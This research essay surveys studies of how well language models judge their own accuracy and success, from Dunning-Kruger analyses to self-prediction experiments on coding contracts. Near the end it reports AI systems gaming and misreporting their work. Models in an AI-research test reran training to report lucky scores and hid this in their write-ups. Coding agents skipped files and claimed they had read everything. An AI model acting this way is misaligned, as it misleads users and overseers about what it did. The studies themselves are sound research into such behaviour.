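Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, argued that two simpler causes would produce the same graph. One is a tendency, shared by everyone, to think oneself better than average. Suppose four models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on a test, and each guesses that it scored 70%. The worst model overestimates its score by 50 points, and the best underestimates by 10. On a graph, these errors look like a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, even though the worst model has no less insight into its performance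 than the best, because all four made the same guess.

Regression to the mean is the other cause. Suppose two students would each get 60% in the long run, but on one short test the first is unlucky and gets 50%, while the second is lucky and gets 70%. If both estimate 60%, the lower scorer looks overconfident and the higher scorer looks underconfident, although both judged their ability correctly. This matters less for language models, because researchers can give them thousands of questions, which largely averages out luck but not shared bias.

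Later critics extended the argument. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) pointed out that because test scores are bounded, someone who scores close to zero has almost no room to underestimate their score, so nearly all errors must be overestimates. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) suggests that the Dunning-Kruger effect may simply follow from the hard-easy effect, the tendency for overconfidence to rise with difficulty. Any given task is harder for less skilled people, so they would be the most overconfident on it.

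Dunning, Kruger and their colleagues replied that these causes explain only part of the effect. In one of the original experiments, poor performers took a logic test and then had a short lesson in logic. After the lesson, they lowered their estimates of how they had done on the test, as the theory predicts. *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2008) corrected for the unreliability of the tests and still found most of the effect. Offering people money for accurate estimates did not remove it either.

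The disagreement is hard to settle with average scores and average estimates. Researchers can learn more by checking whether people who do badly are also worse at telling which of their answers are right. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) tested this with a statistical model of self-assessment and data from large online experiments on grammar and logic, and concluded that low performers were less able to judge whether their answers were correct.

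The same test works for language models. Suppose the model scoring 80% in the example states much higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, while the model scoring 20% states equal confidence in both. The weaker model would then be worse at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones, an ability called discrimination, and the shared guess of 70% could not explain the difference.

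If only AUROC fell with skill, that would fit Kruger and Dunning's account, in which people who know less are less able to spot a wrong answer because they lack the relevant knowledge. If a measure that corrects for skill, such as the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, also fell, that would show that weak models make poorer use of the information they have.

### Studies that compare average confidence with average accuracy

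Most studies that report a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models do not test discrimination. The idea that models show this effect dates back at least to *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (Singh, Devkota and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models of that year 40 questions each and had them rate their confidence before and after answering. They counted ratings above 7 as high and below 5 as low.

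Singh and colleagues' counts provide some evidence against a Dunning-Kruger effect, because the less accurate model was much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4 gave high ratings to all 40 of its answers, and 15 of them were wrong. Claude 2 got fewer questions right, but after answering, it gave high ratings to 18 answers, of which 14 were right, and low ratings to 14 answers, all of them wrong. Forty questions are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers warned against treating their results as definitive.

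*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), from Microsoft Research, is more relevant to low-feedback domains because it includes subjects for which there is little training data. It gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and asked about their confidence in single answers, unlike experiments on whole coding tasks. The models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than about Python or JavaScript. Weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, also overestimated themselves more than GPT-4o did.

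We would expect both patterns if every model stated similar confidence in every language. The study also measured relative confidence by showing a model two questions at a time and asking which it was more confident it could answer. These comparisons could have tested discrimination, but the researchers averaged the results for each language instead of checking whether the model chose the questions it got right.

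The study's statistics are also unreliable. It reports the same correlations between overestimation and performance, with the same p-values, for the 37 languages and the six models. The main rank correlation is 0.775 with a p-value of about 0.00000002, which is possible with 37 data points but not with six, so the figures for the models appear to be copied from those for the languages. The text also interprets this positive correlation as showing that overestimation rises with performance, but the abstract reports the opposite.

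Ghosh and Panday (2026) asked four models 6,000 questions each in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*. Kimi K2 got 23% right and stated 96% confidence on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81% right and stated 99.5%. Ghosh and Panday call this a Dunning-Kruger pattern, but it closely resembles the example in which every model guesses 70%. All four models stated high confidence, so the one with the lowest score had the largest gap between confidence and accuracy.

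They also report how closely each model's confidence tracked whether its answers were right, and the weakest model did no worse than the strongest. The rank correlations were all low: 0.16 for Kimi K2 (the weakest), 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (the strongest), and about 0.17 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The data have problems too. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a test with four options per question, where random guessing would score about 25%, so the grading program may have failed to recognise many of its answers. The paper reports a mean confidence of 86 and a standard deviation of 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ratings between 0 and 100 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 35, so either some recorded ratings were off the scale or the calculation was wrong.

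*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence differently, by how often a model gives a definite verdict on whether a claim is true. The study tested nine older models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. Llama-2 7B gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of claims, and about 60% of its verdicts were right. GPT-4o gave them on fewer than 40% of claims under some conditions, and up to 89% of its verdicts were right.

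A shared bias can't explain this result, because the weaker model was more willing to commit to a verdict than the stronger one. However, a model can raise its accuracy by skipping hard claims, so accuracy and willingness to commit are not independent. Qazi and colleagues therefore compared the models on claims that all of them had judged, and the pattern remained. They showed that larger models were more cautious, but a developer can train a model to hedge without making it any better at recognising its errors.

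### Whether weak models are worse at spotting their errors

Studies that do measure discrimination give mixed results. Some of the best evidence for a real effect comes from very small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave around 90% or more of their answers the top confidence rating. Their AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, not far above chance.

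*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) also found that stated confidence tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better where accuracy was higher. The rank correlation was 0.71, but with only six combinations of model and test, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

Other comparisons don't show a steady relationship. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92 on medical cases. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller and older model, had 0.87, while the newer GPT-5-nano had only 0.64. Each figure comes from 108 trials. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also found that discrimination varied widely among language models and did not closely follow accuracy.

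Cacioli provides the most direct evidence against the effect, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a measure that adjusts for accuracy. On trivia, the base version of Llama 3 was the least accurate, getting 48% of the questions right, but its confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were correct. Gemma 2 was the most accurate, at 63%, but its confidence removed only 15%. On a second set of questions, the models' ranking by accuracy was unrelated to their ranking by this measure.

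An earlier version of Cacioli's paper made the stronger claim that the least accurate models had the most informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that claim after finding that the automatic scorer often missed correct answers inside longer sentences. It had marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong. Such errors can make a model that answers in longer sentences look both inaccurate and overconfident, which is another reason to be cautious about Kimi K2's results.

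Cacioli measured confidence from token probabilities, not from what the models stated. The AUROCs on trivia ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, well above those for the stated confidence of models of similar size. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that small models have information about their errors but that their stated confidence leaves most of it out. If so, the models report their confidence poorly, whereas Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people lack the information in the first place.

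A model's confidence may also depend on why it lacks skill. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, weakened models in several ways, including making them smaller, damaging part of their memory and cutting their reasoning short. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence, depending on how they had been weakened. Partial or outdated memories produced much more overconfidence than complete ignorance.

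If the result holds in finance and medicine, overconfidence in those fields will be greatest where a model has some information about the subject but not enough, rather than where its skill is lowest. For example, a model may state low confidence about an unknown company because it has no information to use, but high confidence about a famous one because its training data included years of old news, even though that news doesn't help predict next year's share price.

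It is also possible that stated confidence reflects how hard a question seems in general and provides little information about the particular model, as Moran and Whiting (2026) argue in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. Such confidence could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions.

None of these studies repeats Kruger and Dunning's method of asking people how they ranked against others. Moore, one of Michael's co-authors, has run an experiment that comes closer. People and language models guessed how others had answered survey questions, then estimated their own and others' scores, which allows overestimation, overplacement and overprecision to be measured separately. The Social Science Prediction Platform collected forecasts of the results until November 30, 2026, under the title *Overconfidence in people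 and Large Language Models*.

### How often current models guess

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. More recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It records whether a model answers or responds that it doesn't know, but it doesn't collect a confidence number. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

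The company calculates what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Leading models from autumn 2026 differ widely on this measure.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Published in 2026 |
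|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 92% | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |

The September figures are from Artificial Analysis (2026), which notes that GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than GPT-5.6 Sol without losing accuracy. The October figures are from the company's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the November figure is from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The rise from 51% to 59% shows that newer models don't always guess less.

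The most knowledgeable models guess more than some less knowledgeable ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall score, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus answers about 65% of questions correctly, gets 17% wrong and declines the rest. Carbon answers about 59% correctly but gets 5% wrong. It ranks higher because it declines more often when it doesn't know the answer.

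The overall scores have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, which results in a negative score.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much skill, however. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard earlier in 2026. A model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate is therefore a poor measure of discrimination unless it is read alongside accuracy.

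AA-Omniscience also covers only facts that someone already knows. If a model can't remember a date, "I don't know" is a good answer, and another model or a reference book can supply the date. Nobody knows what a share will cost in a year, so a model that declined to answer whenever it didn't know would never make a forecast. An investor needs an accurate probability from the model, but the test doesn't measure how accurate a model's probabilities are.

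## Experiments in which models predict their own success

An investor has to decide whether to trust a model's share picks before the model has made any, so its confidence in a finished answer comes too late to help. The investor needs to know how often the model will be right, and whether the model's estimate of this will improve once it has tried the task or seen a few results.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments in which models released in 2024 and 2025 predicted their own success on programming problems. Automated tests can immediately mark solutions right or wrong, so the researchers could show models their results in one experiment and withhold them in the others.

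### Estimates before starting

Barkan and colleagues showed each model 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench test and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. They warned the model that failing after predicting success would have severe consequences. Separately, they had the model attempt every problem. They switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before replying, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem first and then judged its finished answer.

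Every model predicted that it would solve more problems than it did. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would not, with an AUROC above 0.5. Among the Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed any trend with general ability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as ability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve, although most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

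Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found a clearer trend by testing whether models' choices depend on how likely the models are to be right, rather than using what they say about themselves. The evidence for this dependence is increasingly strong in leading models released since early 2024. Models may be improving faster at acting on their chances of success than at stating them, but Ackerman used factual and reasoning questions rather than programming tasks, which could also explain the clearer trend.

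### Whether attempting a task helps

Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model judges its chances of success better once it is partway through a task. They used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, which involve fixing a reported problem in existing code. The model could run up to 70 commands. It estimated its chance of success after each one and again after submitting its work. The researchers told it that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates, not whether it solved the task.

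Running commands gives a model plenty of information, such as error messages, but not the results of the final tests. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off) had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after their first command.

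The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence first rose quickly on the tasks they would eventually solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. It then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, which closed the gap. The models may have treated the amount of work they had done as evidence of progress. Several of them regained some ability to distinguish successes from failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submissions.

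Reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their own success, and some were worse. But they were far better calibrated than the others on LifeEval, the age-at-death test. There is no equivalent of LifeEval's actuarial tables for predicting whether a particular bug fix will work.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people. In three of its five studies, both groups estimated their scores before and after a task. In one, they guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches depicted. In the other two, they answered two-option trivia questions, 22 on popular culture in one study and 30 on life at an unnamed university in the other. Everyone first saw the correct answers to a few practice items and estimated their score for the main round. They then completed that round without feedback and estimated their score again.

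| Task | Participant | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | People | 62% | 66% | 64% |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 63% | 66% | 80% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 50% | 72% |
| Popular culture | People | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 63% | 78% | 78% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73% | 64% | 68% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 67% | 62% |
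| University life | People | 52% | 60% | 56% |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 54% | 76% | 76% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64% | 63% | 68% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47% | 60% | 58% |

People lowered their average estimate in all three studies. Gemini raised its estimate every time, most of all on the drawings, where it recognised about one sketch in twenty. ChatGPT raised its estimate sharply on the drawings and barely changed it on trivia. The paper's figures show that Claude Haiku lowered its estimates on both sets of trivia and ended up closer to its real score, although Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, that only the people appeared able to adjust.

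However, lower estimates were not always more accurate. On popular culture, people's initial estimates were almost exactly right, but by the end they expected to do worse than a coin toss. Claude Sonnet had underestimated itself on the same questions, so it became more accurate by raising its estimate. Haiku's adjustment also didn't help users judge which answers to trust, since its AUROC was 0.48 on one set and 0.54 on the other. Each chatbot result on trivia averages 100 runs, but those runs repeated the same few dozen questions, so the results are weak evidence of how the chatbots would do on different ones.

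The other two studies are closer to low-feedback domains because they involved forecasts. Over ten weeks in 2023 and 2024, people and chatbots predicted the winners of American football games and then estimated how many of their predictions would be correct.

| Participant | Correct | Estimated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 59% | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66% | 67% | 0.55 |
| Bard | 57% | 66% | 0.60 |

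ChatGPT's average estimate of its own success was almost perfect, although its AUROC was not clearly better than chance. This fits the prediction that a model's confidence falls to match its skill.

The match between ChatGPT's estimates and its football results could also be a coincidence. ChatGPT gave nearly the same estimate every week, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Later versions estimated in advance that they would get 66 to 78% right on drawings and trivia, but they got 54 to 63% right. If ChatGPT habitually expects to be right about two thirds of the time, its estimates would match its football results even without self-knowledge.

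The study of the Academy Awards has the same weakness. On average, Gemini estimated that it would pick 6.13 of nine winners correctly, and it picked exactly 6.13. But all 15 runs covered the same nine awards, so a couple of surprise winners would have made it look overconfident.

### Ratings of effort and ability

Researchers usually ask models how confident they are, but people also judge their chances by how hard they had to work or how able they feel. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ratings of this kind are useful for models too. Twelve models attempted 38 tasks, ranging from mathematics and coding to translation and moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its confidence, its ability, the effort the task took and how pleasant the task was.

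For most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by 6.7 AUROC points (on a 100-point scale) for proprietary models and 8.9 points for open ones. These figures somewhat overstate the practical gain, because the researchers chose the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Pleasantness and the other emotional ratings added little.

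Changing how a model is asked for its confidence can partly close the gap between confidence and other self-ratings as predictors of success. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 mini for its four best guesses and its confidence in each, its confidence reached an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its ability rating. For the open models Qwen and Llama, effort ratings predicted success much better than confidence did, however the researchers asked for confidence.

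They also tested ratings made in advance. On the harder tasks, they let models decline questions, with or without first reflecting on their confidence, effort or ability. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that each model got right.

| Model | Must answer | May decline | Confidence first | Effort first | Ability first | All three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 |
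| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 29.3 |

Claude improved much more when it reflected on effort than when it reflected on confidence. Gemini hardly improved under any condition. Its advance ratings became more informative when it reflected on effort, but it rarely declined the questions it would get wrong.

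These effort ratings concern single questions, not a whole field such as share prices. Averaging a model's ratings over many forecasts would give a rough rating for the field, and there is some reason to take that average seriously. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings reflect more than the wording of the question. They also helped predict errors even after the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

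However, effort predicted success best on tasks that require several steps of reasoning, where a harder problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake. It was much less useful on recall questions, because a model spends no more effort on a wrong answer than on a right one. A share-price forecast might also take very little effort and still be no better than a coin toss, because the difficulty comes from chance, but none of the 38 tasks tested this.

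An effort rating of 3 out of 10 also has to be converted into a probability, which requires known outcomes. Combining the ratings effectively requires them too. On the harder tasks, a statistical model trained on known outcomes raised AUROC by 0.11 for proprietary models and 0.17 for open ones, compared with confidence alone. Simply averaging the ratings, which requires no outcomes, lowered it by about 0.1 for both.

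### Nine paid contracts

In their remaining experiment, Barkan and colleagues did show models their results. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. All earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, along with a running total of the model's profit.

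The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They replaced some of these problems for two models released later. They used all 512 sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so each new contract had an even chance of being solvable, whatever had come before. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that accepted only the contracts it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

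The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most from failure, and their profits rose greatly. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, which is the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. At the end, all the models still expected to solve more than half of the contracts.

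The successful models were hardly any better at telling which contracts they could complete. AUROC rose only slightly for most models and not at all for Sonnet 3.5. The successful models made more money mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Suppose, for example, that a model is offered 100 contracts, can complete 50 of them, and accepts any contract it estimates it has more than a 75% chance of completing.

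| | Contracts it can complete | Contracts it can't complete | Confidence at first | Confidence after some failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look easier | 35 | 20 | 95% | 85% |
| Look harder | 15 | 30 | 80% | 70% |

At first the model accepts every task and earns nothing, because its 50 successes and 50 failures cancel out. After some failures it lowers every estimate by ten points. The second group then falls below 75%, so the model accepts only the first group, where 35 successes and 20 failures earn it $15. Its AUROC is 0.65 before and after the change, because lowering every estimate equally leaves their order unchanged. Its average confidence is still 78% after the change, while its actual success rate across all the tasks is 50%.

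The expected profit per contract offered is (*h* − *f*)/2, where *h* is the share of solvable contracts the model accepts and *f* is the share of unsolvable ones. A model that accepts everything has *h* = *f* = 1 and an expected profit of zero, however well it can tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. By becoming more selective, it can profit from that ability without improving it. If its AUROC were 0.5, *h* would equal *f* at any level of selectivity, and accepting fewer contracts would not raise its expected profit.

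A modest fall in confidence had a large effect because the models demanded a high stated chance of success. Someone who cares only about average profit should accept anything above 50%. Barkan and colleagues worked out how much each model seemed to dislike losses from the threshold at which it switched from declining to accepting. At a threshold *p*, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

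*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *w* is the model's current profit and *u* is the value it places on that profit. If *u*(0) is 0, *u*(1) is 1 and the threshold is 75%, then *u*(−1) must be −3, so losing a dollar matters three times as much as winning one. All the models were averse to risk by this measure. Their decisions also followed a threshold quite consistently, which led the researchers to call them approximately rational, given their inflated estimates.

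The calculation assumes the model acts on the percentages it states. A model that discounted its inflated percentages, treating "75%" as an even chance, would make the same choices without any loss aversion. In either case, its stated confidence would predict its decisions better than it predicted its success.

Barkan and colleagues also told the models in the prompt that some contracts were very challenging, and that having accepted and failed a contract was a sign of overconfidence. They didn't run a version without this advice, so some of the models that learned might not have done so unprompted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed even with the advice.

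Models received feedback only on contracts they accepted. This did little harm here because overconfident models accepted enough contracts to get feedback on their failures. A model that was too cautious from the start would have declined contracts it could have completed, and would have received no feedback to correct the error.

### Research whose results take longer to check

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that research agents are usually tested only on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Real research also produces numbers quickly, but other people may need much longer to establish whether a result is new and holds up.

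*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train language models. It compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Adjusted for the extra time it took, Sol's method produced 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable's produced none.

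The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which let them report the luckiest scores. Even if a method is useless, when scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both models also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged relying on existing work.

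This differs from overconfidence, because both models wrote in their working notes that the extra runs would inflate their scores. Fable described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. The notes were more accurate than the reports, so a model can assess its results fairly well and still mislead a user who reads only the final report. Scores were available throughout, but they were noisy, so the models could use them to make a failure look like a success.

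Two models working on one research problem are a small sample, but NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a larger scale in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*. They asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared the agents' reports with records of what they had opened. In two thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, the agent didn't tell the user about the skipped files, and often claimed to have read everything. When agents made such claims, they missed planted errors almost twice as often as when they completed the review.

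### When no outcomes arrive

The first of the nine contracts is the closest match to a low-feedback domain, because the model has read a warning that some of the work is very hard but hasn't seen any results. All the models Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident on that contract despite the warning. Fischhoff and Slovic also found that a warning alone was not enough to prevent overconfidence in people.

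Eight results can reveal gross overconfidence, because a model that really could complete 90% of its contracts would fail four or more of the first eight only about once in 200 sequences. But eight are far too few for a model to learn which share prices are predictable, if any are. Quick feedback might therefore lead a model to make fewer forecasts without improving the rest. If its AUROC for share prices is close to 0.5, an investor who follows its advice would gain only the savings on trading costs.

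A user could try to make up for missing outcomes by telling the model how earlier forecasts turned out. Fang and colleagues, whose work Barkan and colleagues cite, do this by adding a summary of past successes and failures to the prompt. The record would have to come from the same kind of task, since a model can't judge how well it predicts share prices from its results on eight programming contracts.

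In Bittel's article, Oppenheimer suggests that a chatbot might judge itself more accurately after thousands or millions of trials. It could get that many in programming, but not in forecasting share prices a year ahead.

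## Whether the stated number describes the model that states it

In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiments, few models became much better, after seeing their own results, at telling which programs they could write. This may be because stated confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for models in general, which can still look like self-knowledge.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both get 40 easy ones right and 40 hard ones wrong. The other 20 are ten chemistry questions, which only A gets right, and ten law questions, which only B gets right. Both models state 95% confidence on the easy questions, 5% on the hard ones and 50% on the other 20. Each then has an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.98, which are excellent scores. But because their stated confidence is identical on every question, A's describes B just as well as it describes A, and someone with a chemistry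 question can't use it to tell which model to ask.

### Twenty models and a shared sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting tested whether confidence is specific to the model expressing it, using 20 models ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six sets of 421 to 1,000 questions each. Before a model attempted a question, they asked it for a yes or no on whether it could answer without extra help, such as the passage containing the answer. On five of the sets, they also asked models that had succeeded with the help whether they could have managed without it.

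Moran and Whiting assumed that a model says yes when its hidden level of confidence reaches its threshold, and no otherwise. Suppose one model says yes to 80 of 100 questions, and another says yes to 40 of those 80 and no to the rest of the 100. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41, but Moran and Whiting's method treats the two models as agreeing perfectly about which questions are harder and differing only in how readily they say yes.

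A single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in this hidden confidence on general knowledge questions, and for less of it on academic and legal questions. The results for mathematics and programming violated the method's statistical assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat that part as exploratory.

They then checked whether the questions the models collectively judged hard were the ones they collectively got wrong. The table shows the correlation for judgements the models made before attempting the questions. "Contentious" questions are those that between 10% and 90% of the models got right, and that between 10% and 90% judged they could answer.

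| Question set | All questions | Contentious questions |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Academic subjects | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Law | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Scientific programming | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Much of the agreement came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. Removing these questions lowered the correlation, but some of the drop is a statistical effect, because removing extreme cases weakens almost any correlation. Height, for example, predicts weight less well among people of nearly the same height. One exception was mathematics problems that models judged after solving them with help, where the correlation barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.34.

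Moran and Whiting's most direct test compared the models in pairs. If each model's stated confidence describes that model, then one that states it can answer a question should do better on it than one that states it can't. On a scale where 1 means the more confident model always does better and 0 means confidence is unrelated to which model does better, the average was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on the other mathematics set.

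Even these small values can arise without any insight into particular questions. A model that always says no and always fails will look well calibrated next to any competent model. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every set except the easier mathematics set.

The exception came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model was a reasoning model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, many reasoning models had solved it and then reported how that went. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. The distinction may not matter to a user, since confidence based on an attempt is still specific to the model. But an attempt is only informative if it gives some sign of whether it succeeded. Working through an equation often does, whereas writing a share-price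 forecast gives little indication of whether the price will rise.

### Two objections

A model that is 55% sure of one answer and 95% sure of another says yes to both, so yes-or-no judgements lose any self-knowledge in that difference. Each model also gave only one judgement per question. Moran and Whiting partly addressed these limits by asking a few models each question 20 times and using the share of yes answers as the measure of confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgements did. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 for the group average and 0.63 for GPT-4o's own judgements. But averaging over many models also cancels out individual mistakes, so the group could predict better even if each model had some knowledge of its own limits.

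Models may also share most of their limits because they learned from similar text. A single factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in which general-knowledge questions the models got right. If models mostly fail on the same questions, a shared estimate of difficulty is largely correct for each of them, and there is little difference in ability for a model to know about. Moran and Whiting accept this, but the problem remains for the contentious questions, where models differ and confidence is a poor guide.

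### Whether outsiders can predict a model equally well

Other researchers have tested self-knowledge by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether a reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Each model's predictions about itself stayed accurate even after the researchers deliberately changed how it behaved.

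Later results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations of its behaviour helped predict what it would do more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had the advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other model predicted its own.

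Predicting one's own behaviour is also different from predicting whether one will be right. A model could reliably predict that it will forecast a rise in a share price without being able to predict whether the forecast will be correct.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is weak evidence, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about as well. When the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers.

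*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such comparisons could miss real self-knowledge. The researchers trained probes, which are small statistical models, on the internal activity of three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they read questions. The probes predicted whether a given model would answer correctly. On full tests, a probe using another model's activity usually did as well as one using the model's own. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so anything that predicted one model's success would usually predict another's.

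Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models differed. On factual questions, probes of a model's own activity now predicted consistently better than the best outside probe, closing about 5% of the gap between it and perfect prediction. They had no advantage in mathematics. The factual result fits the small advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found on trivia in 2022.

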